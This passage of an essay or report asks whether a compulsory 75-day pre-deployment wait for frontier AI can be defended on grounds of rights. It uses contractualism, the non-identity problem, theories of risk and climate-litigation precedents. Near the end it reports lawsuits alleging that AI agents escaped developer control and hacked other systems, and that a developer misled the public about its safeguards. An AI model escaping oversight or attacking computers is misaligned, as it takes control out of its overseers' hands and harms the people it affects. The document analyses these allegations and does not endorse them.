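A legislature that makes the 75-day wait compulsory can also defend it without adding up benefits. It can argue that developers may not expose people to a grave danger those people never agreed to, just as a factory may not poison its neighbours' water because its customers gain more than the neighbours lose. The argument has five steps:

1. Everyone has a claim not to be exposed to a serious risk of death or other grave harm without a justification they could reasonably accept.
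2. Frontier developers expose other people to such a risk, and most of those people have not agreed to it.
3. Developers can't justify the risk if a precaution would reduce it at a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.
4. The 75-day wait is such a precaution, and it protects people fully only if every developer that creates the risk follows it.
5. Developers therefore owe it to the people they endanger to follow a shared standard, and governments owe it to those people to require one.

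If the wait removed no risk, it would respect nobody's claim, so a defender still needs evidence of what it changes. On this view, each developer has some duty to take care even when it acts alone. Caution may not be in a developer's interest unless its rivals are cautious too, but that doesn't excuse carelessness, just as a factory can't excuse poisoning a river by pointing out that other factories do the same. The standard still has to be shared because people remain in danger until all the developers comply.

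### Consent to risk

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge and asks the passengers first. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström complains that the head of OpenAI, unlike the driver, has asked few or none of the eight billion people his models might endanger.

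Asking each person for consent wouldn't work, because if one refusal could stop a new model, no large project would go ahead. If a refusal couldn't stop it, the person who refused would be exposed to the risk without consent. Häggström therefore wants collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Even then, American voters couldn't consent on behalf of Kenyans or of children born in 2060, and the minority wouldn't have agreed to a danger that the majority accepted.

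Waiting also burdens people without their consent, since nobody has asked dying patients whether they agree to a delay. Because both choices do this, the lack of consent is no reason to prefer either one, but it does explain why each person burdened is owed a justification.

### A grave loss to one person

Cost-benefit analysis lets many small gains outweigh a death. If a 75-day delay costs each customer $25 and a life is worth $10 million, sparing 400,000 customers the delay is worth as much as saving one life.

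*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) illustrates what seems wrong with this. An unconscious man is lying on a railway track, and a bystander can stop the train by pulling a lever, which will make all the passengers late. It seems she must pull it, however many passengers there are. No passenger suffers the total delay. Each is only slightly late, while the man would lose his life without the delay.

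The best-known theory of this kind is contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects them, and we compare their objections one at a time, without adding them together. Some philosophers relax the second rule and allow *partial aggregation*, in which objections add up if each is close enough in seriousness to the most serious one. Saving ten people from quadriplegia may then matter more than saving one from death, but preventing any number of headaches could not.

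Comparing people one at a time supports waiting when those who would lose by it are customers who want a better chatbot, but it makes waiting harder to justify when one of them is dying.

### Can people who don't exist yet have claims?

Some philosophers object that a person who doesn't exist can't have anything, including rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* sets out the usual answer, which is that future people will have rights when they exist, and that our actions now can violate those rights later. Suppose a developer knowingly leaves a fault in the software that controls a hospital's power supply, and in 2060 the fault cuts the power and kills a 20-year-old patient. The patient had rights by the time the fault killed her, even though she didn't exist when the developer left it in the software.

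It doesn't matter that the developer couldn't have known the patient's name, because it only had to know that hospitals would have patients who need electricity.

Whether future people have rights against us depends on what a right is. On the *will theory*, having a right means being able to demand or waive what somebody else owes you. People in 2060 have no such power over us, so on this theory they have no rights against us. On the *interest theory*, a right protects its holder's interests, whether or not the holder can enforce it. The interest theory seems the better guide, because babies can't demand or waive anything either, and few people conclude that they have no rights.

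### The non-identity problem

Suppose a country repeals the 75-day wait in 2027. New AI products arrive sooner, and this changes who meets whom and when couples conceive. A child conceived on a different night comes from a different egg or sperm and is a different person, so by 2090 hardly anyone alive would have existed if the wait had stayed in force. (Much smaller policies have such effects. The European Commission has found that its Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births.)

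In 2090 a woman called Mia lives in a country whose hospitals never recovered from an AI-assisted attack that the wait would have prevented. Her life is hard but worth living. She can't say that the repeal made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born. The same is true of nearly everyone around her. If an act can be wrong only if it makes somebody worse off, the repeal seems to have wronged none of them.

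Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous with the example of a community that uses up its natural resources. Life is slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards, but the people born into the worse period would not have existed if the community had chosen differently. Parfit concluded that there must be some moral reason against such a choice, even though it is worse for nobody.

The problem doesn't affect people who are already alive, or children whose parents would have conceived them at the same moment anyway. Many possible victims of an AI disaster in the next few decades are already alive, so a defender of the wait can rely on their claims without solving the problem. To rely on the claims of people like Mia, a defender needs one of several replies to it.

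### Replies on behalf of later generations

One reply is that we can wrong people without making them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated his right not to suffer discrimination. Similarly, Mia might have a right not to be left without working hospitals, even though she gains overall from the choice that led to this.

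Parfit answered that people who are glad to be alive may in effect waive such a right. A surgeon who opens an unconscious patient's chest to save their life does nothing wrong, since we can assume the patient would agree. Others reply that people can be glad to exist without giving up the right. The argument from rights may also condemn too much. If it is always wrong to have a child whose rights will be violated, then an enslaved couple wrongs any child they have, which seems unfair to the couple.

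A version based on exploitation avoids that result, because the enslaved couple takes no unfair advantage of the child. A generation that enjoys faster AI and leaves the danger to its successors arguably does exploit them. This version fits the repeal well, though it would not explain what was wrong with a reckless policy that benefited nobody.

Another reply sets a threshold below which no one may be left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* defends a double standard of harm, under which an act harms people if it makes them worse off than they would have been or leaves them below the threshold. Mia has a complaint if the threshold includes basic medical care and she lacks it, but not if she merely has a lower income than other people would have had.

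This is probably the most useful reply for a regulator, because it gives a standard something definite to protect, such as working hospitals and a population that can still govern itself. Its weakness is the choice of threshold. If the threshold is high enough, almost any loss can count as a harm, while a low one gives later generations little protection.

The philosopher Rahul Kumar argues that we owe duties to types of people. A parent owes proper care to their child, whoever that child turns out to be, and a child who doesn't receive it can complain as the person in that position. A developer might likewise owe care to whoever will live with the systems it leaves behind. Mia could then complain that she didn't receive the care due to someone in her position, without claiming that she would otherwise have been better off.

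Critics see a gap in explanations that rely on a description such as "the people of 2090". The people of 2090 may be worse off under one policy than the people of 2090 under another, but they are different people, and it is not obvious why Mia should complain about a comparison with strangers. Kumar's account is stronger than one based on the description alone because it identifies a relationship that creates the duty, but Kumar still has to show that developers have such a relationship with people born decades later.

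### Extinction

None of these replies helps if everyone dies, because then nobody fills the place of a later victim. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause various kinds of psychological trauma.

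Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Someone who is never born has no standpoint from which to reject a principle, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a burden on any individual.

An AI system that killed everyone would still wrong eight billion people, about as seriously as anyone can be wronged. But the trillions of people who might have followed would not make that wrong any greater. It also seems to follow that the end of humanity would wrong no one if everybody freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls positions like this *equivalence views*. They hold that extinction is bad only because of how it comes about. On *further-loss views*, the end of humanity is an additional loss.

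Johann Frick, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes another loss that doesn't depend on the claims of possible people. In Fanciullo's summary, Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, like a natural wonder, a great work of art or a culture, and that the right response to that value is to want humanity to survive. On this view, the number of future people matters much less, because a small population that lasted would preserve what is valuable.

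Someone who uses Frick's argument to justify the wait is no longer arguing from rights, since humanity as a whole is not a person to whom developers owe a justification. They also have to decide what has to survive. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that this depends on what we value about human beings. If we value reason and culture, intelligent machines might preserve some of what we value.

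Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to both philosophers' assumption that never being born can't harm anyone. If they are right, possible people could have claims, and much of the total view's argument from the huge number of future people might apply again. *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) argues that deliberate extinction would wrong our ancestors, who sacrificed life and livelihood for posterity, by making those sacrifices less worthwhile. Even a peaceful, voluntary extinction would then have victims, but this point can't add much to a case against killing eight billion people.

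### A one-in-a-million risk to a billion people

Contractualists disagree about how to compare complaints when nobody knows who will be harmed. Some judge *ex ante* (before the event), so each person's complaint is the possible harm discounted by its improbability. Others judge *ex post* (afterwards) and consider the full complaint of whoever is harmed.

Suppose skipping a safety test exposes each of a billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. On average, 1,000 people die. In return, each of the billion gets a better product sooner, which is worth $25 to them.

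Skipping the test gives each person a $25 benefit and a one-in-a-million risk of death, which costs each person $10 if a life is valued at $10 million. Judged before the event, everyone gains $15 and nobody has a complaint, so the developer may skip the test. Judged afterwards, the developer may not skip it, because someone who died has a far stronger complaint than someone who missed a $25 benefit.

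The comparison changes if skipping the test would save one patient who is otherwise certain to die. If we judge complaints by the risk each person faces beforehand, the patient's complaint is a million times as strong as anyone else's, so the developer should skip the test, even though 1,000 people will probably die as a result. If we judge complaints by what actually happens, the 1,000 deaths outweigh the one, because most contractualists accept that we may save the greater number when the harms are equal.

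A further complication is whether people's risks are separate. If a billion people use the model and it gives fatal medical advice to one user in a million, about 1,000 people will almost certainly die. If the danger is instead a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that would kill all billion, there is a 99.9999 per cent chance that nobody dies.

If a complaint of death is not discounted, the developer still may not take that chance. But then no one may open a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant either, however small the risk of a falling plane and however many hours the passengers save. To avoid this, Curran discounts complaints judged after the event by how unlikely the choice is to make the difference, and only then compares them. In the pandemic case, this leaves a billion complaints, each as weak as it was before the event.

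| Method | Skipping brings $25 to each person | Skipping saves one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up gains and losses | Skip | Test |
| Before the event | Skip | Skip |
| Afterwards, full complaints | Test | Test |
| Afterwards, discounted, separate risks | Test | Test |
| Afterwards, discounted, all or nobody dies | Skip | Skip |

### Frick's defence of judging before the event

Frick defends the first method with a choice between two vaccines for a million children, all of whom will otherwise die. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a one in 1,000 chance of death. Frick argues that if a guardian could reasonably choose the second vaccine for one child, the same reasoning holds for every child, and an official can tell each of them that it was their best prospect. Judging afterwards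 forbids the second vaccine, because about 1,000 children will die and a paralysed leg is a much smaller burden than death. It may also forbid aviation and bridge building, which are almost certain to kill somebody.

Opponents reply that the method gives too much importance to ignorance. If officials knew which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail, they couldn't justify it to those children, and it seems odd that not knowing who they are makes it acceptable. The method also appears to allow a lottery that picks a few people for deadly medical experiments, provided everyone's prospects improve. Frick answers that a policy must be justifiable at every stage, and that nobody could justify the experiment to someone the lottery had picked.

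*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another objection, arguing that judging risks before the event can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation. If the risk was justifiable to them, they seem to have no complaint when the harm occurs. But most people think that a patient hurt in an AI-assisted attack on a hospital is owed something, even if the developer took reasonable care.

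Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk rather than by what anyone knows about it. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a finished model either has a dangerous fault or it doesn't. On this view, a developer that hasn't looked for the fault can't weaken people's complaints by pointing to its own uncertainty. The proposal is hard to apply in practice, since a regulator can act only on the available evidence.

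### What follows for the distant future

Curran applies these methods to longtermism. In the main example, a philanthropist can either save ten patients who will otherwise die or pay for AI safety research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster that would kill a country of 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives on average, so it is the better choice if we add up the benefits. But if we compare individual claims one at a time, each patient's claim to be saved from near-certain death is much stronger than anyone's claim to be spared a risk of one in two million.

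Curran argues that partial aggregation doesn't justify the research, because such small risks aren't serious enough to be weighed against a death. Most of us think a passer-by should cross a road to save a choking child despite a tiny risk of being run over. Curran argues that if that risk is too small to excuse the passer-by, it is also too small to count against the child. Judging the research by its outcome doesn't justify it either, since Arthur can be almost sure that it will save nobody.

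These results don't depend on the non-identity problem. Curran assumes that future people have ordinary claims on us and finds that these claims are weak, because we can rarely change distant events with any confidence.

Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, concedes that the same reasoning has an implausible consequence. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million people in a city, and the government can either remove the danger or pay for one patient's treatment. Comparing claims one at a time favours the patient, but most people would expect the government to deal with the volcano.

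Curran suggests judging such measures together, as a programme. A government that protects many towns from floods and eruptions can be almost certain of saving somebody eventually, and that person's claim can justify the whole programme. This defence probably fails for measures aimed at the distant future, because each changes the odds so little that a government would need an impractical number of them to be almost certain of saving anyone.

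AI standards fall somewhere in between. The invented reduction in risk from the 75-day wait, 0.04 percentage points, is close to the volcano's 0.05. But if the total risk of extinction from AI is 2 per cent, even a programme that removed all of it would have a 98 per cent chance of saving nobody from extinction. By the AI Futures Project's figures, a strict safety regime has about a one-in-three chance of preventing a takeover, which makes for a much stronger complaint, though still a heavily discounted one.

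The argument from individual claims is stronger for smaller disasters, since the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought one more likely than not by 2050. We could justify a standard that reliably stopped attacks on hospitals by pointing to people we expect would otherwise be harmed. Arguing from individual claims therefore favours a standard aimed at likely, repeated harms, while the total view gives priority to preventing extinction.

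Curran's examples also differ from the wait because Arthur is choosing whom to help and didn't create the danger they face, whereas a developer did create the danger from its AI. Most people think the duty not to endanger others is stronger than the duty to rescue them, which strengthens the claims of those at risk. But this duty doesn't forbid every small risk, because then it would forbid driving to work.

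### Developers and patients

Developers have rights too, including freedom to do research, use their own property and make contracts. These rights don't normally include permission to endanger strangers. For example, a landowner may not store explosives beside a school. A 75-day delay also takes little from any one shareholder. Developers have a better objection if the authority can't show that their models are dangerous, or if the rule makes them wait while an equally dangerous rival continues.

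Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it. That seems fair, since they create the risk and know most about it. But Häggström also argues that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a model will encounter, so requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban. A workable rule therefore has to specify how much evidence is enough.

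Sick people have the most serious claim against these standards, which may delay cures. A patient may have no right to make a developer invent a drug, but a government that imposes the standards slows down people who are willing to try. This is worse than failing to help, just as stopping a stranger from throwing a rope to a drowning man is worse than failing to throw one. The common reply that nobody owes patients a cure, while everybody has a duty not to endanger others, overlooks this difference. The government's best answer is that the work it slows down might endanger other people.

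Suppose the wait lowers a dying patient's chance of a cure by one in 100 and everyone else's risk of death by one in 2,500. Judged before the outcome is known, the patient's complaint is 25 times as strong as anyone else's, so a strict contractualist would have to reject the wait. With partial aggregation, the result depends on whether a complaint 25 times weaker is serious enough to count. If it is, the very large number of people at risk will probably justify the wait.

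Exempting medical researchers from the wait, with safeguards, may be better than choosing between these groups. Contractualists compare principles, so they could find that nobody can reasonably reject a wait with this exemption, even if someone can reasonably reject a wait without it.

### What a rights-based case must show

A defender of the wait has to say who holds the claim and what it protects them from. They need evidence that developers impose a serious risk and that the wait reduces it. They should say whether they judge complaints before or after the event, and show that the people who lose most from the wait have a weaker complaint than the people it protects. If some of the people protected will be born decades from now, the defender also needs a reply to the non-identity problem.

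The most common error is probably switching methods partway through the argument. An advocate begins with one person's right not to be endangered, then adds that trillions of future people have the same right. For those numbers to count, the advocate has to defend adding claims together, and then also has to add up the claims of patients and customers on the other side.

Some advocates treat any risk as a violation of rights, which would forbid driving as well as AI. Others accept a limit on risk but apply it to one model at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release. If 35 successive models each carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity's chance of surviving them all would be slightly below one half.

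Curran notices another mistake that the argument about programmes allows. If a set of standards will almost certainly save lives, a useless standard can be added to the set and appear to share its justification. A legislator who defends the 75-day wait as part of a larger safety programme should therefore be able to say whose claims would go unmet if the programme went ahead without it.

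## Using rights that courts and treaties recognise

A court can act on a moral claim only if a constitution, treaty or statute recognises it. No court appears to have ordered a government to adopt an AI safety standard. The nearest precedents are climate cases, in which several courts have accepted that delaying action today violates someone's rights.

Defending a standard in court is much easier than getting a court to impose one. If a legislature passes the 75-day wait and developers challenge it as a violation of their property rights or freedom of research, the government usually only has to show that it pursued a legitimate aim, such as protecting life, in a reasonable way. Judges also tend to leave uncertain predictions to legislators. Someone who wants a court to impose the wait on an unwilling government must first establish standing to sue, then prove that doing nothing breaks the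 law.

### The German climate decision

In 2019 Germany passed a Climate Change Act requiring it to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. The Act set yearly limits up to 2030 but none for later years. Adults and children in Germany complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, as did 15 people in Bangladesh and Nepal and two environmental associations.

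They mainly argued that the state had failed to protect their lives and health, and they lost on this point. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) confirm that the state has a duty to protect people from climate change, even before it has injured them. But the court finds a breach only when protective measures are missing, plainly unsuitable or far short of their goal, and Germany had taken some measures.

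The complainants who lived in Germany won on a different argument, about their own future freedom:

1. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so any limit on warming implies a fixed amount that people can still emit, known as the carbon budget.
2. The German constitution obliges the state to halt warming eventually. Parliament had set the limit at well below 2°C, and preferably 1.5°C.
3. Emissions allowed until 2030 would use up most of Germany's share of the budget. The government's expert advisers put that share at 6.7 billion tons from 2020, and less than one billion would remain after 2030. That is under a year and a half of emissions at the 2019 rate.
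4. The state would then have to restrict travel, heating and almost everything else very suddenly.
5. The existing law therefore already threatened the complainants' freedom, and parliament had to plan how to spread the burden over time.

The judges described fundamental rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom". They accepted that the complainants were already affected, because nobody can reverse the emissions and a lawsuit filed in the 2030s might come too late. The complainants in Germany could sue even though nearly everyone there would face the same restrictions. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not use this argument, since German restrictions would never apply to them. The associations had no standing to sue as "advocates of nature".

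The court also recognised a duty to protect future generations, but only an *objective* one, meaning that the state has the duty although nobody holds a matching right. The judges reasoned that people who are not yet born do not yet have fundamental rights, so nobody can bring a complaint on behalf of a child who will be born in 2060. Because the complainants were all alive, the court could decide the case without addressing the non-identity problem.

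The court ordered parliament to set out, by the end of 2022, the path for emissions cuts after 2030. It left the Act in force and did not require larger cuts before 2030. Parliament went further within months, raising the 2030 target to 65 per cent and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

A German citizen could try a similar argument about AI. If developers race ahead now, the government may later have to shut down systems that hospitals and employers have come to depend on, which would be much more disruptive than waiting 75 days before relying on a model. But AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget, because nobody knows how many more powerful models developers can build before a government has to stop them. If the danger is extinction, there will be no later restrictions to challenge, and the citizen has to rely on the duty to protect life, where the court gives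 parliament the most freedom.

The same court's 1978 decision on a new kind of nuclear reactor at Kalkar may be a closer precedent for AI. The judges had very little experience of accidents to go on. They held that demanding absolute safety would rule out almost every use of technology, and that citizens have to live with the remaining risk once the best available science practically excludes a disaster. This reasoning would defeat a demand for proof that AI is perfectly safe. It would also help someone defending the wait, since few experts would say that science has practically excluded a disaster from frontier AI.

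### Four later climate cases

Four other courts have since dealt with the same problem. Two decided lawsuits, and two gave advisory opinions, which explain the law without binding anyone.

| Court | Who brought the case | Rights and duties recognised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, *KlimaSeniorinnen* (April 2024) | A Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women, and four individual women | Living people's right to respect for private and family life | Switzerland violated the right and must choose measures to correct this |
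| Montana Supreme Court, *Held* (December 2024) | 16 people aged 2 to 18 when they sued | A state constitutional right to a clean and healthful environment | The court struck down a law that stopped agencies from considering greenhouse gases |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights (July 2025) | Chile and Colombia | A right to a healthy climate, which present and future generations share | Advice only |
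| International Court of Justice (July 2025) | The UN General Assembly, after a campaign by Vanuatu and Pacific students | States' duty to prevent serious environmental harm | Advice only |

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, four women lost their individual claims because none could show that she was exposed to an especially intense danger and urgently needed protection. Their association won because Switzerland had missed an earlier target for cutting emissions and had never worked out a carbon budget. The judges observed that later generations will bear a growing burden and can't take part in today's decisions, but held that states owe duties under the European Convention on Human Rights to people who are alive now.

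The most useful part of the judgment for AI is its test for causation. The women didn't have to prove that Swiss policy had caused anyone's illness, only that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. Supporters of the 75-day wait might meet that test with evidence that testing finds dangerous faults, even if they can't show that it removes 0.04 percentage points of risk. However, the judges relaxed their rules on when associations can sue specifically for climate change, and they may not do so for AI. A favourable judgment may also achieve little. Two months after this one, the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

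Montana's constitution requires the state and each person to maintain and improve the environment "for present and future generations". In 1999 the state's highest court ruled that this protection applies before environmental harm occurs, and it took the same preventive approach in *Held*, a later climate case. It rejected the state's argument that Montana's emissions were too small to matter. Under the court's modest remedy, agencies must be free to consider emissions but don't have to refuse any permit. Few American plaintiffs can rely on a constitution like Montana's. In 2020 a federal appeals court dismissed *Juliana*, a climate case brought by 21 young people, because it thought judges had no power to order and supervise a national climate plan. Someone who asked a federal court for a national AI standard would meet the same objection.

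The Inter-American Court went furthest for people not yet born, who share in the right to a healthy climate as members of a group. It also held, by four votes to three, that no treaty can override the ban on irreversible damage to the ecosystems on which life depends. (An AI system that killed every human being and spared the forests might not break that rule.)

According to the International Court of Justice, a state's duty to prevent environmental harm includes regulating private companies. The court judges risk by both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so a small chance of an enormous harm can require action. It treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules, so the principle doesn't give future generations a claim of their own. Governments and courts can cite the court's opinion in a dispute about AI, but they would have to argue that its reasoning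 extends beyond the environment.

### Declarations and an official who speaks for later people

The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations are the most direct statement that people not yet born have rights. A group of legal and human rights experts adopted them in February 2023. No government has to follow them, but lawyers can cite them as expert opinion. The experts point out that no human rights treaty limits rights to people now alive. They treat discounting the burdens placed on future generations as a form of discrimination, and by that standard much of the practice described earlier would be discriminatory. They also want states to regulate, and where appropriate ban, research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to later people. Their examples include genetic engineering and geoengineering, and a drafter could easily add frontier AI.

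Governments adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. They promised to consider the needs and interests of future generations and to make more use of forecasting and long-term evidence. The declaration isn't legally binding and gives nobody a new right to sue. A legislator can cite it to show that governments accept protecting future generations as an aim, but it doesn't specify how much today's customers should give up for them.

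Both documents define future generations as people who do not exist yet and will inherit the Earth. This definition covers people born after a disaster that leaves survivors but, read literally, not people who would exist only if humanity avoided extinction.

A 2015 Welsh law created a commissioner to represent future generations. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews their decisions and publishes recommendations, which the bodies must take reasonable steps to follow unless they have a good reason not to. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway around Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. It is hard to tell how much her opposition mattered, because the road would also have cost well over £1 billion. The commissioner has no veto, and a High Court judge refused to let opponents of a school closure rely on the law because its duties were too general.

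A commissioner with stronger powers might not last. In 2001 Israel's parliament created one who could delay bills to examine them, but it let the post lapse after a single term. An AI regulator could still copy the Welsh arrangement at little cost. Its commissioner could comment on the 75-day rule before the regulator adopted it, and insist that the regulator publish the undiscounted effects on people in 2080. The commissioner would need the power to demand information from developers, because advice based only on public documents would add little.

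### Does international law already require states to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it is above zero.
2. The precautionary principle, that governments should act against grave threats without waiting for proof, has become a general principle of international law. It covers threats to humanity's existence as well as environmental ones.
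3. The right to life obliges states to protect people, and not merely to refrain from killing them.
4. States therefore have to regulate AI before anyone has proved that the danger is real.

The third step is the strongest. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths beside an Istanbul rubbish dump, where methane had exploded two years after experts warned the authorities. AI developers' public warnings would likewise make it hard for a government to claim it could not have foreseen an AI disaster. But the experts in Istanbul knew what might explode and how to prevent it, whereas AI experts disagree about both.

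The second step is more doubtful. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. In 2011 an international tribunal on seabed mining saw only a trend towards making it part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The International Court of Justice has since treated precaution as part of the care a state must take to protect the climate. That helps the argument, but it doesn't show that states have accepted the same duty for every technology.

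A probability above zero is also too low a threshold, since physicists couldn't show that the risk from a particle collider was zero either. The German judges required "sufficiently reliable indications" of serious or irreversible harm, which is a better test because it excludes pure speculation without requiring proof. The reported AI break-ins probably meet it for cyberattacks. For extinction, a supporter would have to rely on expert surveys. The article says the same researchers who feared a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war put the odds of an existential one at 10 per cent or higher, but the two findings seem to come from different surveys.

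If all four steps succeed, they establish a duty to take reasonable care. That duty doesn't require the 75-day wait, because a state might satisfy it with audits, incident reports or a shorter testing period. The state would also have to consider the lives of patients whose treatment the wait delays, because they have a right to life too.

Enforcement is the argument's greater weakness. Most frontier developers are American. The United States has ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life, but it declared that American courts can't apply the relevant articles directly, and it denies that the treaty protects people abroad. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The argument is likely to be more useful to a diplomat negotiating a new agreement, or to a lawyer in a European court, than to someone suing in California.

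### The lawsuits of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Chatbot subscribers had already sued several of these companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down, and the nonprofits wanted a court to make them stop.

Their case does not rest on human rights. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) invokes a Californian statute that prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Nagle, in *Just the Docs*, it makes a single claim, that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

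- recursive self-improvement
- developing AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that they want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model. They also want the court to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own. These limits would be far stricter than the 75-day wait. No ruling had been reported by early December.

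To sue under the statute, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, so any protection for future people depends on losses to the four organisations that are suing. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This may be enough, because California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

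Nuisance law can protect people born long after the wrongdoing. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order that three companies pay to clean up lead paint in houses built before 1951, because the companies or their predecessors had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. Many of the children at risk were born half a century later, but the court did not have to decide whether unborn people have rights. The case concerned an existing hazard, though, since the paint was already on the walls and doctors could measure lead in a child's blood.

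The nonprofits' evidence for a catastrophe includes statements by executives. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The plaintiff in an earlier case concedes in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was "probably joking". A judge couldn't tell from even serious estimates of this kind how much risk a freeze on five American companies would remove.

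A freeze that delayed AI's extra growth by a full year would also cost the United States about $4.6 trillion, on the assumptions of the break-even calculation above. To justify that cost, it would have to cut the risk of everyone's death by about 0.14 percentage points. The companies can also argue that judges should leave such a decision to politicians. OpenAI argued this in the earlier case, where a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could demonstrate safety measures.

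California's own lawsuit, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, is narrower and looks stronger. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on the July attack on Hugging Face, and alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that its agents had escaped and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This is much easier to show than a claim that the harm outweighs the value of AI. A judge could require secure test environments without deciding whether AI might cause human extinction.

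A lawsuit against one developer can't create a shared standard. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request is pending. An OpenAI spokesman replied that policies should apply to the whole industry, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. His argument is self-serving but right, since OpenAI's customers could switch to a rival.

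### Applying climate reasoning to AI

Some of the reasoning in climate cases applies easily to AI. Judges have accepted that a danger can affect people now even if the harm comes later, that a threat to everyone can still violate an individual's rights, and that a government can't wait for certainty when the damage may be irreversible. People who sue over AI risks may have an advantage over climate claimants, since many forecasts of AI disaster fall within the lifetimes of people who can sue today.

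AI differs from climate change most in how well its effects can be measured. Scientists can estimate how much a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet, so judges could compare Germany's emissions with a carbon budget. The budget was uncertain, and the judges did not treat it as a hard limit, but they relied on it to show that parliament needed a plan. A judge considering the 75-day wait would have no accepted estimate of either the danger from one more model or the benefit of one more test.

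The courts' answer to the objection that one country's efforts are too small is also less convincing for AI. If Germany emits a ton less, the atmosphere usually ends up with less carbon dioxide, even if emissions rise somewhat elsewhere. Slowing Germany's AI developers could instead raise total risk by helping less careful rivals abroad. A complainant would need evidence about those rivals, which no climate complainant needed in the same form.

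The climate complainants also had official targets. Germany had written a temperature limit into law, and Switzerland had missed its own emissions target. The judges could hold both governments to commitments they had already made, without choosing a safe level of warming themselves. Governments have not agreed on an acceptable yearly chance of an AI catastrophe or on a pass mark for dangerous models. Judges are much more willing to enforce an existing limit than to set one, so campaigners who want courts to protect future generations from AI would probably do better to get a measurable limit written into law first.
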